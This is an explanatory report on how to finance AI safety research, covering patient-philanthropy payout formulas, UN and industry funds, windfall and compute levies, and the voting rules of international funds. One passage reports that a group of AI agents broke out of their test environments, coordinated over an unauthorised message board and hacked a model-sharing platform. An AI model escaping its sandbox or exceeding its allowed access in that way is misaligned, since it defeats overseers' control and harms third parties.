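The economist Philip Trammell, whose research inspired the fund and who sits on its management committee, is the best-known advocate of patient philanthropy. The argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

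1. The capital will grow faster than the cost of the work it is meant to pay for.
2. People will learn how to spend it better.
3. The fund will keep its assets and its purpose.
4. So a gift will do more good if the fund invests it and spends it later.

Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024) bases its growth estimates on the American stock market's average return over the past century, about 7 percent a year after inflation. At that rate, $2 million becomes about $16 million in 30 years and $128 million in 60. The article also raises the possibility of multiplying a gift by 750,000, which takes 200 years at 7 percent. Over the same period, the multiple is about 17,000 at 5 percent and about 2,500 at 4 percent, the Crop Trust's target. The American market was also one of the most successful of the century, so investors in other countries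 would have had good reason to expect lower returns.

An endowment gains from waiting only if its fund grows faster than the cost of the protection it will buy. If the fund grows 5 percent a year and that cost rises 3 percent, the gain from waiting is about 2 percent a year. Early spending on prevention can easily return more. If donors had invested their $98 million for smallpox eradication at 7 percent for ten years, the money would have roughly doubled, but the world would have lost $13.5 billion in benefits.

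When an endowment should spend also depends on what other funders do. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models private funders who support the same good but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, patient funders spend nothing early and impatient ones spend nothing later. One reason to divide spending this way is that a patient fund that spends now may only replace money that others would have spent, whereas few others are saving for 2080. This reasoning holds only if others are funding present needs. Governments have underfunded pandemic preparedness for decades, so a fund could add a good deal today.

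The second premise is easier to accept. Founders Pledge calls the strategy "watch then pounce". It is especially appealing for AI safety research, where it is unclear which projects will work. But much of the missing knowledge will come from research that somebody has to fund now, so if every donor waits for better evidence, it will arrive late.

The third premise becomes less likely to hold with every decade. Trustees can lose the money, a government can seize it, and a later board can reinterpret the purpose, depending on who can enforce the original terms. If the chance of losing the fund in one of these ways is 1 percent a year, the fund has a 37 percent chance of surviving a century intact. That risk lowers the expected return by about one percentage point a year.

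### Who goes without while the fund waits

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor who gives $10 billion directly to poor people today. The recipients could invest it in the same kind of index fund and earn the same 7 percent. If they would rather spend it on food or a roof, a donor who invests the money instead needs a reason for overruling them.

This is a strong objection to delaying cash aid. It has less force for public goods, because a poor family cannot buy its own share of a global surveillance network, and people who are not yet born cannot receive a transfer. Even so, saving for later generations leaves less money for people who need protection this year, many of whom are much poorer than those generations are likely to be.

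Money may not be the main obstacle. Inside Philanthropy (2021) raised the possibility of endowed funds for individual catastrophic risks that would support researchers throughout their careers, but doubted that money and expertise alone would be enough. In its view, climate change had shown that funders also need to take part in political battles long before a crisis.

### Ten years or a century

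The objection that disaster may come first is open to calculation. If a catastrophe makes the remaining money useless, every dollar in reserve on that day is wasted. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for the best share of a fund to spend each year, which goes back to the economist Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

best payout = (rη − r + δ) ÷ η

Here r is the real return, and δ is the discount rate, which can stand for the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as the budget grows. Doubling a year's budget halves the good that one more dollar does if η is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η is 2.

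When η is 1, the formula reduces to δ, so the best payout is the yearly risk. The return doesn't affect it, because a higher return makes saving more rewarding but also makes the fund richer, and the two effects cancel.

Two hypothetical funds each hold $10 billion and earn a 4 percent return. Both groups of trustees believe there is an 80 percent chance of a catastrophe, but one group places that risk within the next ten years and the other spreads it over a century.

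| | 80% risk within ten years | 80% risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe each year | 15% | 1.6% |
| Best payout if η is 1 | 15% | 1.6% |
| First year's spending | $1.5 billion | $160 million |
| Capital after ten safe years | About $3 billion | Nearly $13 billion |
| Best payout if η is 2 | 9.5% | 2.8% |

The first fund should spend most of its money within the decade, and the second should let its capital grow. With η at 1, a 4 percent annual payout would be right if the same 80 percent risk were spread over about 40 years. Even an urgent fund might hold some money back, as the last row shows, because a field with few capable research teams may not be able to use $1.5 billion well in a single year.

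Uncertainty about the timing favours patience more than one might expect. If trustees thought the two cases equally likely, the same reasoning with η at 1 implies that they should start at about 3 percent, because saved money can be used for many more years if the danger turns out to be slow.

But the formula treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, and prevention is meant to lower it. If researchers develop a safety method in year two instead of year nine, it gives seven more years of protection, and by year nine it may be too late. The best payout is therefore higher, especially for the first fund. If good projects are available, the trustees would be right to spend faster than the table suggests.

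Pandemics and AI call for different payouts. A slow, permanent payout is reasonable for a pandemic preparedness fund, because even after a severe pandemic the world would still have to prepare for the next one. For AI, the right payout largely depends on how soon the danger comes. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* warns that advanced AI systems "are arriving sooner than expected". Trustees who agree should plan to spend their capital. Foundations endowed with AI company shares face the same choice. Founders Pledge's own Global Catastrophic Risks Fund spends now, and the charity suggests that donors worried about AI give to both funds.

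### Twenty-five years of budgets at once

Once donors have paid into an ordinary endowment, they have little power to cut off its funding. The Crop Trust must invest endowment gifts permanently, so a government that loses interest can refuse to give again but has no yearly payment to withhold. Trustees can still cut grants at a board meeting, and a market crash can force cuts within weeks. A state that seized the assets would have to publicly break its commitments to the other contributors, and would face worse consequences than France did for redirecting a tax.

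Raising the capital is much harder, because with a 4 percent annual payout donors have to provide 25 times the yearly budget in advance. A health minister with $100 million can pay for $100 million of laboratories now or give the money to an endowment that provides $4 million a year and needs 25 years to pay for as much. A minister who wins few votes by spending on preparedness will win even fewer by putting money into an endowment, and a government in debt has to borrow that money and pay interest on it.

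Loans like those for the forest facility reduce the apparent cost, but ministers still have to fit them into their budgets. The British treasury said in 2025 that it could not afford to invest while it was trying to reduce the national debt, and the government announced a £400 million loan only in September 2026. Indonesia promised $1 billion once Brazil moved forward with its own contribution. Its representative told the November summit that Indonesia had been "waiting for President Lula to be re-elected".

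## Proposals and existing money for AI safety research

Governments have not created an international fund for AI safety research. The proposal people most often mistake for one is the Global Fund for AI, which a UN advisory body recommended in 2024 to pay for AI capacity-building in poorer countries. A grant might help a university in Malawi buy computing time and adapt an existing model to a local language. The fund would not support research on how to keep advanced models under human control.

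### The Global Fund for AI

The July 2025 United Nations report that sets out the fund's design sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. The fund would start with tier 0, where computing power, reliable electricity and trained staff are scarce and private investors expect too little return. It would help each country reach a minimum level of skills, computing, data and reusable models, and write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

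The initial commitment would be $1 billion to $3 billion. The report projects that this would lift a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. Governments and foundations would contribute voluntarily. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and representatives of the recipients would guide the fund, and independent technical panels would assess its investments. The fund could have a limited life, with benchmarks and an exit strategy for when it meets them.

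If 50 countries shared $3 billion over three years, each would receive $20 million a year. That would buy useful equipment and training, but AI chips quickly become outdated and staff would still need salaries after the fund closed. The hope in the report is that better-prepared countries could by then borrow from development banks.

Its most unusual idea is a donation from large technology platforms of 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a term it does not define. The amount of business this would require is easy to work out:

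| Income wanted each year | Transactions needed at 0.05% | Transactions needed at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2 trillion | $10 trillion |
| $3 billion | $6 trillion | $30 trillion |

People worldwide spend roughly $6 trillion a year in online shops, and $30 trillion is more than a quarter of world output. The top row is the fairer test, because $3 billion spread over three years is $1 billion a year. Even so, most of the largest platforms would have to join.

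How much shareholders would notice the donation depends on the business, although the report says they would hardly notice it. An online shop that keeps 2 percent of its sales as profit would give up a fortieth of that profit at the top rate. The report cites Unitaid's ticket charge as an inspiration, but airlines must collect that charge by law. The Cali Fund is a closer comparison because its payments are also voluntary. The first payment it received was $1,000.

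The report also suggests paying for data centres with bonds modelled on Gavi's vaccine bonds. This looks like a poor match, because donors could still be paying for the chips long after they become obsolete.

Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion fund, the top of the range, at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) quotes him as saying that this was less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is true of companies with more than $300 billion in revenue, such as Amazon and Apple.

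In July the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for the fund at the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) lists the fund as a way to finance AI infrastructure. Later that month Guterres said in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). There is no sign that he has published them. A UN progress page, *Objective 5.9*, lists only one milestone for the financing work, the 2025 report, and marks it as completed.

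The next opportunity was a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Organisers expected "calls to action and pledges", according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The summit issued a call for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sum. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips.

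allAfrica (2026) still described the fund as a proposal at the end of the summit and reported no pledge to it. As of early December, then, nobody appears to have promised the Global Fund for AI any money. Guterres leaves office at the end of the month, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep asking.

Capacity-building and safety research overlap in testing. A UN scientific panel told the Bridgetown summit that AI models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A team that tests a model in its own language protects local users and may find faults that the developer missed. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The fund could reasonably pay for both kinds of work, but the 2025 design does not reserve a share for either.

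### Money that reaches safety researchers

Leading AI companies have set up only one joint fund for outside safety research, and it is small. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. That comes to about $3 million a year so far. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, the companies' own industry body, has run the fund since.

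The fund supports independent research on making advanced models safer and on standard tests that third parties can run. It has made two rounds of grants. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles, and has not announced any new money for the fund.

The British government's Alignment Project comes closer to a pooled international fund. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million and partners including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The project is international and needed no treaty, but it has no permanent revenue, and the British government could decline to renew its share to save money.

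Companies also give computing power. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the chipmaker will provide British academic laboratories with $50 million of computing a year for five years. The laboratories will study the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Academic teams often cannot afford to experiment on large models, so the computing should help, although laboratories can't use it to pay researchers' salaries. The $250 million is presumably the price a customer would pay, which is more than Nvidia's cost of supplying the computing.

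Companies have pledged far more for AI research with other aims. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, an American programme that uses AI for scientific research. That is almost ten times Nvidia's British pledge. Scientists who learn to use a company's products may later buy them, which gives companies a stronger commercial reason to donate to such programmes than to independent safety tests.

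Philanthropy pays for much of the AI safety work that nobody has a commercial reason to support. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Every country can use the lessons of such an investigation, and no government had to pay for them.

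Some AI philanthropy covers more than safety research. Humanity AI, a pooled initiative of American foundations, has $500 million. Digital Watch's *Humanity AI launches $500M initiative to build a people-centred future* describes safety as one part of a wide programme that also covers democratic rights, creative ownership, education and employment.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has made the largest promise. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received about 26 percent of the shares, then worth around $130 billion. It committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning protection against harms from AI. In its announcement, the foundation did not divide the money between the two or set a deadline. If a tenth went to safety research, that would be $2.5 billion, 250 times the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million.

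| Source | Amount | Form and period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Grants since October 2023 |
| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Grants, from 2026 |
| Redwood Research's grant | $36 million | Philanthropy for one organisation |
| Nvidia's British pledge | $250 million | Computing, over five years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Part of $25 billion | No deadline, shared with health research |

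Without the OpenAI Foundation, these commitments come to about $330 million, and three-quarters of that is computing rather than cash. The list omits Coefficient Giving's other grants, the budgets of government AI institutes and companies' own research. For comparison, Shulman and Thornley's package allowed up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance in the United States alone.

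There is no reliable worldwide total for AI safety research funding. Leading developers do not publish comparable figures for their safety spending, and they could define safety work differently. Information about China is also limited. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, of 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, compared with about 36 in June 2025. The research is evidently growing, but there are no figures for its funding.

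Companies probably spend more on AI safety research than all outside grants combined, but they can cut this spending without anyone else's approval. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to date to a new team working on the control of very advanced AI. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share. No contract backed the pledge, and no outside body could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

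### Donors who own AI shares

Many donors to AI safety research made their money from AI companies or hold shares in them. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) lists funders exposed to these companies, including employees of the leading developers, the OpenAI Foundation and some of the field's largest individual donors. Chen asks how likely the companies are to lose around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter cited an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

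Such a crash would cut the OpenAI Foundation's stake from its 2025 value of $130 billion to $26 billion. The foundation would then have to sell almost everything it owned to keep its $25 billion promise.

A rise in share prices would have the opposite effect. Stan estimates the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and ties it to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Safety researchers probably couldn't use close to $40 billion a year, and shareholders will have other causes to support. But even 1 percent would be $400 million a year, more than the total of the commitments above excluding the OpenAI Foundation's.

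Another of Chen's commenters suggests that the exposure may not matter, because safety funding would be much less useful after a crash. If share prices fell because AI had stopped improving, the danger would also be further away, and the money would have arrived roughly when it was needed.

This is true of only some crashes. Share prices could also fall because cheaper rivals had caught up or, in a case Chen raises, because a government had shut down one company in favour of another. AI would then keep advancing while the donors became poorer, and research teams that broke up would take years to rebuild. This alone would make public money a useful addition, since health and science budgets do not depend on the share prices of a few AI companies, although a general recession could reduce both the budgets and the share prices.

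### The Windfall Clause

The best-known proposal for binding AI companies in advance is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A company would sign a legally binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became extraordinarily large. The threshold is a share of world output, so it rises as the world economy grows.

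The 2020 proposal includes an illustrative scale that works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The dollar amounts here assume a world output of $110 trillion:

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Annual profit | Share owed on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1–1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
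| 1–10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Over $11 trillion | 50% |

A company with a profit of $100 billion would owe nothing. At $200 billion, it would pay 1 percent of the $90 billion above the trigger, or $900 million. At $2 trillion, it would owe $9.9 billion on the second band and $180 billion on the third. The total of about $190 billion is fifteen times what donors pledged to the Global Fund in its latest round, and the company would still keep more than 90 percent of its profit.

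The case for signing early is that nobody yet knows which company, if any, will earn so much. A board that considers such profits very unlikely gives up little in expectation by signing, and gains some public goodwill. It has more reason to sign if its competitors do, because they would then be committed to putting some of the money to good use if one of them earned it instead. Once one company is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to agree.

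The clause would be hardest to enforce when it mattered most. A company could move its profits to a subsidiary that had not signed, or spend revenue on expansion before it counted as profit. A careful contract could close some of these gaps, but a company earning 10 percent of world output would have great influence over any government whose courts tried to enforce the contract.

OpenAI is a partial test of this kind of promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so that a $10 million investment could earn at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. Its 2025 reorganisation replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit received a very valuable stake, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions before allowing the change. Still, the company and its investors rewrote the arrangement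 when it began to seem that returns might reach the caps.

The clause is also badly timed for safety research. It was meant to spread the benefits of AI, and a company would pay nothing under it until it had become richer than almost any in history. Researchers would need the money years earlier. A fund could not borrow much against the promise either, because investors could not tell whether the profits would ever come.

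### Charges on revenue, chips and computing

A charge on revenue would bring in money much sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in 2025 that AI companies might pay 3 percent of the revenue from their models to the government, which would redistribute it to offset the loss of jobs. A charge for safety research could be far lower. If AI companies had $200 billion in annual revenue from their models, a 0.5 percent charge would raise $1 billion.

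Revenue is easier to count than profit, and a company cannot reduce it to zero by spending heavily on growth. Revenue from AI is harder to identify. A company that builds a model into its search engine or office software could say that customers were paying for the software rather than the model. Researchers who release a model for free would pay nothing, however dangerous the model is.

Chips are easier to count. Nvidia sold nearly $200 billion of data-centre products in its financial year to January 2026, so a 1 percent charge on those sales alone would have raised almost $2 billion. The levy would have very few payers, because a handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. Countable sales and few payers are two of the four conditions that helped other levies collect their money. The other two are missing, since the payers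 would receive nothing they want in return and no treaty would back the charge.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. The licences gave the companies a reason to accept a rate fifteen times the 1 percent above. But the money was for the US treasury, and lawyers questioned whether the constitutional ban on export taxes allowed the deal. A country that can charge this much for its own budget has little reason to give the proceeds to an international fund.

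A chip levy would also not reflect much of what makes AI risky. The levy would be the same whether a chip ran a hospital's scheduling software or an agent that attacks other computers, so it would raise money without rewarding careful developers. Chinese manufacturers would gain an advantage if their government refused to apply it.

Some proposals would have companies contribute computing power directly. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that would require developers to reserve minimum shares of their computing for customers and for safety research. The safety research would have to be transparent, which would make safety-washing easier to spot. If a developer spent $20 billion a year on computing, a 5 percent share for safety would be worth $1 billion.

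In the paper's model, this computing can come from customers or from research on more capable systems. Taking it from customers reduces their service but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability, but it also prolongs exposure to risk at every stage and delays benefits to customers. Which source involves the smaller loss depends on how much better the service would be after the risky period.

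In the paper's main case, moving computing from customers to safety research, and moving more of it early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting risk is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Among the tested rules that also slow capability research, the best lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger, so these numbers depend on assumptions and are more useful for comparing the rules than for predicting the risk.

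In the model, a company loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. Some safety work does, so any binding promise would need to define which research counts.

### A joint laboratory

Governments could also pool their money in an institution that does the research itself. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, describes an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers large amounts of computing and access to companies' most advanced models. The proposal is based partly on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. A treaty requires CERN's member states to contribute in proportion to their national income, and together they pay more than a billion Swiss francs a year.

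CERN's funding has been steady for decades, partly because a country that leaves loses something its scientists want. Spain withdrew in 1969 and rejoined in 1983. Members of an AI laboratory would have a similar reason to stay if it had equipment and models that no university could match.

But CERN owns the machine its physicists use, while the most advanced AI models belong to companies. A safety laboratory would depend on those companies for access, and they might refuse for fear of leaks. Ho and colleagues raise this problem and also note that the laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the developers whose systems most need their attention. The laboratory might do more good by sending staff to work inside the companies, if the companies agreed.

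Advanced equipment that governments build together can also be slow to arrive. Members of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, supply most of the parts themselves. Its estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and the start of research has slipped to 2034. An international AI laboratory could rent computing instead of building a unique machine, so it need not take as long. Its members would still have to agree on a site, budget shares and security rules while the models it was meant to study changed every few months.

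A more ambitious 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would give one international consortium the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would ban such work outside the consortium. This would solve the problem of access to models, but the leading AI powers would have to accept the ban and be able to verify it, which would be harder than finding the money.

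### What governments and companies have said

The United States opposes international control of AI. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also said the United States would watch it closely and try to lead in it safely. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

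These statements are about who makes the rules, and they leave some room for joint research. The two largest AI powers have reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents. But a global fund would have to choose which tests to pay for, and a test that many countries adopted could become a standard for American companies. The US government might see that as the drift Kratsios warned about. A fund that paid only for published research would be easier for the United States to accept than one that also evaluated models.

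The United States is willing to pool money for AI when it sets the purpose. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the United States and nine partners have signed a declaration on AI supply chain security, alongside a proposed $250 million fund. The fund's financing is still unclear. The partners want reliable supplies of the goods that AI depends on, which is separate from the safety of the models.

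Other governments want stronger oversight but have mostly not attached money to it. The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international body to oversee it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The tests would need funding. By November, 32 states had signed the call, which Norway and Finland lead. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves and not rely on "a handful of private actors".

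Developing countries mainly ask for access to the technology, as the South Centre did in July. China has courted them with its own World AI Cooperation Organization. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the organisation launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. South Korea plans a global AI hub with development banks, companies and universities to apply AI to problems such as climate change and food security. None of these plans is for safety research, and they will compete with it for the attention of the same finance ministries.

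Companies accept that safety needs to catch up, but not all of them conclude that AI should spread more slowly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South.

### Should companies pay for the risks they create?

When asked at the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wanted the terms of sale to let buyers cut off a model in an emergency.

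Her answer rests on the familiar principle that if a company earns money from an activity that endangers others, the price of its product should include the cost of the danger. Otherwise the company will take more risk than it would if it bore the losses itself. Taxpayers in Barbados had no say in how the company trained its agent and would earn nothing from it, so they have a good claim not to bear the loss.

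Legal liability applies this principle after harm has happened. It gives each company a reason to be careful, but it works less well for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $16 trillion of damage, the estimated cost of COVID-19 to the United States, could pay for only a sixteenth of it. Its owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so the threat of a larger bill would make no difference to them. Some victims might also never be able to prove which system had harmed them.

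A levy can raise money for prevention before anything goes wrong. However, a flat levy does little to encourage care, because cautious and reckless companies with the same revenue pay the same amount. Governments would therefore need liability to influence how companies behave, and a levy to fund the research that no single company has enough reason to pay for. If a levy replaced liability, companies could treat the payment as permission to take risks.

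There is also an argument for having taxpayers share the cost. People in every country would benefit from safer AI, and many already benefit from AI. Research that depended entirely on company payments could also lose funding when the companies' revenue fell, so a mix of levy money and ordinary public grants would be steadier than either alone.

Barbados on its own cannot make a foreign AI company pay such a levy, because the company could stop selling there and lose little revenue. A large group of buyers would have more power. Macron has argued that companies should have to accept a set of AI security principles before entering a market, and governments could make a contribution to safety research one of the conditions. If the 32 states behind the Norwegian and Finnish call did this together, they could start collecting without American membership, though they would need to be ready for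 American threats like those over the shipping charge.

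## Who controls a fund and to whom it answers

If governments persuaded AI companies to pay for safety research, both would want a say in which research to fund. The term "trustee" does not make clear who decides, because it covers three jobs: holding the money, deciding how to spend it and representing the people it should help. In a family trust, an aunt may do all three for her nephew, who can take her to court if she neglects his interests.

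In a financial intermediary fund, the World Bank only holds and transfers the money. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Financial Intermediary Fund for Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness and Response Governance Framework* (2022), the Bank has no duty to review whether a board decision is appropriate. If the board chose a poor project, the Bank would still transfer the money after checking that it was available.

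Board members mostly represent the governments or organisations that sent them, and nobody has the separate job of representing the beneficiaries. The Global Fund comes closest to an exception, because its bylaws (2022) give one of its 20 voting seats to someone who lives with HIV or comes from a community living with tuberculosis or malaria.

The Bank can also hold several roles in the same fund. According to the World Bank's *Understanding Financial Intermediary Funds* (2024), it is trustee of 26 funds, hosts the secretariats of 18 and carries out projects for 20. Different units handle these roles, and the Bank Group received only 10 percent of what the funds paid out between 2020 and 2024. But the Bank has all three roles in the Global Environment Facility, and Bretton Woods Project's *Environment trust fund goals conflict with World Bank* (2014) reports that the Bank's own evaluators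 found mismatched interests between the two, which had made their cooperation less effective over time.

The Bank has the same three roles in the Pandemic Fund, and WHO has a similar overlap. A WHO executive chairs the panel that assesses proposals, and WHO can also apply for the money. When a proposal involves WHO, the panel's vice-chair, who must come from outside the organisation, takes over. This addresses the conflict over WHO's own proposals, but it does less to protect a development bank that competes with WHO for the same grants and has its proposal assessed under a WHO chair.

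### Who can block a decision

The boards of the Pandemic Fund, the Global Fund and the Multilateral Fund all try to reach consensus before they vote. Their voting rules still matter because every member knows what would happen if the board failed to agree.

| Fund | Voting seats | What a contested decision needs | Who can block it if all members vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic Fund | 9 donor governments and 1 philanthropy; 9 recipient governments and 2 civil society groups | Two-thirds of each side | Any 4 members on one side |
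| Global Fund | 8 donor governments, 1 company and 1 foundation; 7 recipient governments and 3 civil society or community members | Two-thirds of each side | Any 4 members on one side |
| Multilateral Fund | 7 richer and 7 developing countries | Two-thirds overall and a majority of each side | Any 4 members on one side, or any 5 altogether |

UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Executive Committee* sets out the Multilateral Fund's rules. A single side can block a decision only if four of its seven countries object, compared with four of ten members in the Global Fund, so a small faction has less power in the Multilateral Fund. Opponents from both sides can also combine to stop a decision with five objections, while the Global Fund's board could overrule six if three came from each side.

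When the Global Fund's board members decide by email, they can refuse a grant more easily than they can approve one. A proposal normally passes unless at least four members on either the donor side or the recipient side object. But a proposal to refuse a grant passes unless at least four members on each side object, so all ten members on the recipient side could oppose the refusal and fail to block it.

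The Pandemic Fund's first design favoured donors. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Sanjay Pradhan warned in Devex's *Here we go again … Pandemic preparedness financing* that a fund run mostly by rich countries was likely to suffer a "legitimacy crisis". After such criticism, governments gave recipients as many seats as donors, according to Transparency International Global Health's *Why the World Bank’s Pandemic Fund Must Get Governance and Accountability Right*, which argued that two civil society seats out of 21 were still too few. Those two seats have little influence on a vote because the nine recipient governments can reach the required two-thirds of their side without them.

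Donor governments get seats according to how much they have paid or formally promised since the fund began. The combined total is divided by nine, and any government whose own total is above that threshold has a seat to itself. The calculation is then repeated with the remaining money and seats, and smaller donors share the seats that are left. On the founding pledges of about $1.4 billion, the first threshold is roughly $150 million. The United States and the European Commission had each promised three times that, but no party can hold more than one seat.

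Because the total is cumulative, a government that gave generously in 2022 and has given nothing since could keep its place for years. CEPI (2022) sets a stricter rule, under which a funder whose time as an observer has run out can return to the funders' council only by signing a new binding commitment.

The two-sided rule has produced deadlock. Rivers recounts in *Board Plans Special Meeting After Failing to Choose an Executive Director* that the Global Fund's board spent more than twenty hours over four days in 2006 trying to choose an executive director. Nearly all the donor side backed Michel Kazatchkine, France's AIDS ambassador, and nearly all the recipient side backed Michel Sidibé, a UN official from Mali. Each man also had the support of about half of the other side, which gave him around 15 of the 20 votes. That was enough for two-thirds of the board but not for two-thirds of each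 side. The board started again and chose Kazatchkine in February 2007.

The Center for Global Development's *Global Fund Delays Leader Choice* (2006) defends the delay, arguing that a director whom half the board had opposed would have been weak from the start. That is a good argument for taking time to choose a leader who will serve for several years, but it would not justify delay in an outbreak. The Global Fund's bylaws let the chair and vice-chair make urgent decisions for the whole board between meetings, and the chair's view prevails if they disagree.

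A second search for a director collapsed in 2017. The Global Fund (2017) then adopted a fallback for the final vote. If a candidate misses two-thirds of both sides, the requirement drops in three steps:

1. Two-thirds of the whole board and a majority of each side.
2. Two-thirds of the whole board, whichever side the votes come from.
3. A simple majority of the whole board, or 11 votes.

A united side needs only one ally at the last step, so it has a reason to hold out. The fallback ends deadlocks by removing the protection that the two-sided rule gave each group.

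Formal votes explain only part of a government's influence over a fund. The United States has one of the 20 votes on the Global Fund's board, which approved the fund's 2026 catalytic investments although the Americans reportedly did not support them. But when the board chose Mark Dybul as director in October 2026, Sassmannshausen reported that he had strong American backing. Health Policy Watch's *US Candidates Among Those Shortlisted in Contentious Global Fund Leadership Race* (2026) had reported in June that the nominating committee dropped the only candidate Germany endorsed. The process was confidential, and Jirair Ratevosian, a former board member, complained that such selections "should not feel like papal conclaves". Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Dybul, who had run the fund before, would have won without American support.

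Giving donors and developing countries equal seats does not guarantee that a fund will work smoothly. In the Multilateral Fund's early years, most of the $250 million it had approved lay unused, according to Down To Earth's *Squabbles thwart Third World projects*. Donors complained about administrative costs, and developing countries blamed the fund's committee for its narrow reading of the treaty. The fund's later record suggests that the members learned to work together under the same basic structure.

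The main alternative is to give votes in proportion to contributions, as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund largely do. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke and Nievas, 2026) compares who pays, who votes and who benefits in more than 60 international organisations. About 70 percent of payments from the World Bank's main lending arm went to countries closely aligned with the G7, which have 52 percent of the developing world's population. At the UN, where money buys less formal power, about 20 percent went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council, a figure much closer to their share of population. Druschke and Nievas caution that the pattern, though consistent, does not strictly prove that alignment brings in the money.

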